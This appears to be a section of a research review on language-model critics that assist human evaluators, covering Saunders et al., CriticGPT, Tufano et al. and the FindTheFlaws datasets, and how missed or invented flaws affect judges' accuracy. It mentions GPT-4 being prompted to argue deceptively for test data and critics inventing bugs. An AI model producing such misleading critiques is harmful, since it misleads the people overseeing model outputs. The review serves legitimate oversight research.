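In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. OpenAI's contractors read a summary and wrote as many different criticisms of it as they could. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model and could adopt any of them with a click.

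For each question, the researchers used one summary written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person hid a flaw. Six contractors worked on each question, and each saw one of the three summaries, either with or without assistance. The assisted and unassisted conditions therefore covered the same summaries, which is necessary for a fair baseline.

Assisted contractors found about 50% more flaws than unassisted contractors. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the unassisted group, and rated the summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average compared with 5.6. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted.

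Saunders and colleagues recognised that these numbers would have changed in the same direction if people had simply accepted bad suggestions. To check for this, they asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to describe the hidden flaw and then judge the contractors' criticisms.

| Misleading summaries | Without the model's critiques | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
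| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Contractors found more of the hidden flaws with the critiques, and the increase is about two and a half times its standard error, which is good evidence that the critiques helped. But they also made more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose by roughly 70%, although the share of valid criticisms hardly changed, which Saunders and colleagues present as reassuring.

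This check is the closest that either of the two best-known studies comes to measuring how people respond to invalid critiques. It measured how many invalid criticisms ended up in the finished reviews, but not how many invalid suggestions people saw and rejected. It also covered only deliberately flawed summaries. If someone accepts an invalid criticism of a bad summary, the overall verdict is still right, so the check can't show how often critiques led people to reject good summaries.

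The experiment couldn't test a critic that offers no criticism either, because the researchers made the model criticize even perfect summaries. Contractors could, however, see a list of criticisms that left out the hidden flaw. If such a list made them stop looking, they would have found fewer of those flaws than unassisted contractors did. The 45% detection rate can't show whether this happened, because it averages these cases with the ones where the model pointed out the flaw.

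Researchers could still separate the two, because Saunders and colleagues published the suggestions, the contractors' criticisms and the descriptions of the hidden flaws. Calculating how often people accepted invalid suggestions would take more work, because someone would first have to judge the suggestions that contractors didn't use.

In an earlier trial, contractors made 0.74 criticisms per answer without help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. These are raw counts, so they don't show how many of the additional criticisms were valid.

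Saunders and colleagues had first tried something closer to a test of judge accuracy, in which people compared answers with or without critiques. They used the combined view of five unassisted people as the gold label. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but the improvements from model-written critiques were small and could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling. Another problem with this kind of gold label is that a judge counts as wrong for correctly acting on a critique that reveals a flaw the five people missed.

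### Finding bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on two sets of programs. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They could run an earlier critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which human raters had caught during their ordinary work. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious, but less like the mistakes that models make naturally.

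Contractors in the assisted condition received a review form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Other contractors then rated the finished reviews without knowing who had written them.

On the naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred reviews by assisted people to those by unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons. CriticGPT alone did about as well, at 62.8%. Assisted reviews were much more thorough than unassisted ones. They also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

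People therefore seem to have removed only some of the critic's false claims. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of the invented bugs people accepted. They also couldn't measure how often an invented bug made someone reject working code, because every program in both test sets had a known bug. As the worked example showed, a critic that helps on flawed answers can still lower accuracy when most answers are sound.

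So neither study compares how often people accepted an invalid critique with how often unassisted people made the same mistake on the same items.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, people said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. This difference doesn't necessarily show that critiques improved people's judgment.

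The gap suggests that the critic found many real problems, but it doesn't measure the effect of reading a critique. CriticGPT chose the answers in the first group, which may have been worse than average. Some reviewers may also have believed problems that the critic invented. A better test would have people review the same flagged answers without the critiques, and have experts check whether the reported problems are real.

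McAleese and colleagues tested judge accuracy directly in an experiment described in their appendix. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and the researchers describe the results as "broadly negative".

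They suspect that the critic, an early version, couldn't find the bugs, which would make G small. But they report only overall accuracy, so accuracy could also have risen on some pairs and fallen on others. Sorting the pairs by which solution the critiques favoured would help distinguish these explanations. Pairs where the critic found fault with both solutions, or with neither, would need their own group.

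### How thorough should a critic be?

Because more thorough critiques also tend to contain more invented bugs, McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust the balance without retraining the model. The program repeatedly makes CriticGPT quote another piece of the code and comment on it, until it has 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + length setting × number of quoted passages

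where a separate model, trained on people's ratings, predicts the quality. A higher length setting favours longer critiques. The four settings they tried gave averages of two to five quoted passages per critique.

They say they don't know which setting would help human raters most. That depends on how judges respond to each kind of mistake, and an experiment that reported its results separately for each kind could provide the answer.

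In the worked example, judges reject 87.5% of flawed answers when the critic identifies the flaw and 30% when the critic misses it. Each additional flaw the critic catches therefore adds 0.575 right verdicts on average. Judges approve about 96% of sound answers when the critic finds no fault and 50% when it invents one, so each additional invented flaw removes about 0.46 right verdicts. Making the critic more thorough raises pooled accuracy only if it invents fewer than about 1.3 additional flaws for each additional real flaw it catches.

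If judges still approved 80% of the sound answers in which the critic invented a flaw, that limit would be about 3.7. Judges who can recognise invented flaws can therefore benefit from a much more thorough critic. The calculation assumes that judges respond the same way at every setting, although they might start ignoring a critic that complains about everything. It also treats approving a bad answer and rejecting a good one as equally harmful.

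### Whether critiques narrow people's attention

A controlled experiment suggests that a critique can change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 professional programmers carried out 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had inserted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, into twelve programs. The programmers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and others from a review that correctly listed every inserted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

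Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported. Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments found more minor problems than manual reviews did, but no more serious ones. Developers who received either kind of prepared review mostly focused on the parts of the code it mentioned, while those working alone commented on a much wider range of places.

We would expect this if a lack of comments from a critic on part of a program discouraged people from checking it. It doesn't prove that developers missed more problems there, because ChatGPT may have commented on the places that most needed attention. A direct test would compare how often developers found the inserted problems that ChatGPT missed, with and without its review.

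The experiment suits this analysis because developers reviewed the same programs in every condition, and Tufano and colleagues have published their data. But the sample is small. Each program received an average of two reviews per condition, which gives about 96 chances per condition to find an inserted problem. If ChatGPT missed half of the problems, the comparison would use about 48 chances per condition, and the margin of error on the difference would be about ±20 percentage points even if all the chances were independent.

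The 89% figure also doesn't show whether developers accepted invalid comments. They might have rejected exactly the invalid ones, or accepted nearly all of those and rejected some valid ones. Reporting the acceptance rate separately for valid and invalid comments would show which happened.

Even the completely correct reviews didn't save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They evidently did some checking, but this doesn't show how well they would have spotted an invented problem.

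The model judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. Together, the two studies make it plausible that critics make judges less vigilant, but neither measures how much this reduces accuracy when the critic misses a flaw.

### Newer studies mostly test the critics

More recent research on critiques has focused on how accurately models review work, with much less attention to how people use the reviews. Cihan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, tested two models on 492 pieces of AI-written code. In 68.5% of cases, GPT-4o correctly judged whether the code worked, compared with 63.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A judge who always deferred to one of these models would be right equally often, but the study included no human judges.

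*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines overcorrection and false acceptance by model reviewers, and how false acceptance concentrates on particular kinds of bug. If a critic regularly misses one kind of bug, human judges who rely on it may all stop looking for that kind.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, warns against trusting AI reviews too much, still citing findings that match those of Tufano and colleagues. Those findings came from GPT-4, and a current model would probably miss fewer serious problems.

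In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small study from the same month, four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a submission to a machine-learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range fits the possibility, raised in the paper, that AI critiques anchor people's judgments.

Four ratings of a single submission are very weak evidence, and different people gave the two sets of ratings. There was no gold label, so we can't tell from the results whether the critique made anyone more accurate. Close agreement would be useful if the critique was right and harmful if it had missed something important.

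### Data for a better experiment

A proper test needs both correct and flawed answers, with accurate and inaccurate critiques of each. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides much of this material in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts confirmed that solutions were correct or recorded what was wrong with them. The datasets don't include an experiment on how critiques affect human judges, but researchers could use them to run one.

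The programming dataset, Python650, is the most suitable. It contains 648 problems, each with one proposed solution, and about half of the solutions have a bug. For every solution, GPT-4 wrote one argument that it was correct and another that it was wrong. Two programmers then judged the solution and looked for mistakes in both arguments.

Arguing that a buggy solution is correct amounts to missing a flaw, and arguing that a working solution is wrong amounts to inventing one. Researchers could randomly show each judge a solution alone, with the right argument, or with the wrong argument. Every condition would use the same solutions, so wrong critiques wouldn't involve harder problems than right ones. Researchers could then report G and L in the minimum reporting table described earlier, with separate figures for missed and invented flaws.

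The programmers also found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) treats a critique that rightly rejects a solution but names the wrong error as low quality, because it could lead to another wrong answer. Researchers could put arguments that have problems but reach the right verdict in their own group, or leave them out of a first experiment.

However, experts often disagree about what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Their descriptions of the flaw matched the reference annotation only 26.4% of the time, compared with 59.6% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. A language model judged the matches, which adds some uncertainty. The experts were 98.4% accurate about whether a solution worked, so judges' verdicts would have a sound gold label even if their explanations didn't.

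Python650 has other limits that would affect the results:

- GPT-4 inserted the bugs on request, and Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose buggy solutions that it then failed to recognise as wrong. The data therefore can't show how often a critic makes mistakes in ordinary use.
- Some of the invented flaws are GPT-4's own errors, but others came from prompts that told it to find a bug or argue deceptively. Judges may find these easier or harder to resist, so researchers should report them separately.
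- The dataset doesn't include expert descriptions of the bugs in the solutions. It can support a test of whether judges accept or reject a program correctly, but not of whether they find the bug.
- An argument that a program is correct is more persuasive than silence. Testing a silent critic would require another condition, in which judges know that a critic has looked at the program and reported nothing.

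The critic is also old. The newer models that Recchia and colleagues tested came close to expert performance on most of the datasets, so a current critic would probably make fewer and different mistakes. Researchers could instead run a current critic on GPQA Diamond Plus, another of the datasets. It has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct solution and a deliberately misleading one in which an expert has marked the first mistake. Comparing the critic's comments with that mark would show which flaws it missed. Its objections to the correct solutions would likely be invented flaws, which experts could check.

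If the critic made too few mistakes, the researchers could add some. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used language models to insert one kind of error at a time into good critiques that people had written of video descriptions. With the same method, one group of judges could read an accurate critique while another group read the same critique with an invented flaw added or a real one removed. Any difference between the groups would come from that change, although judges might respond differently to mistakes that a critic makes on its own.
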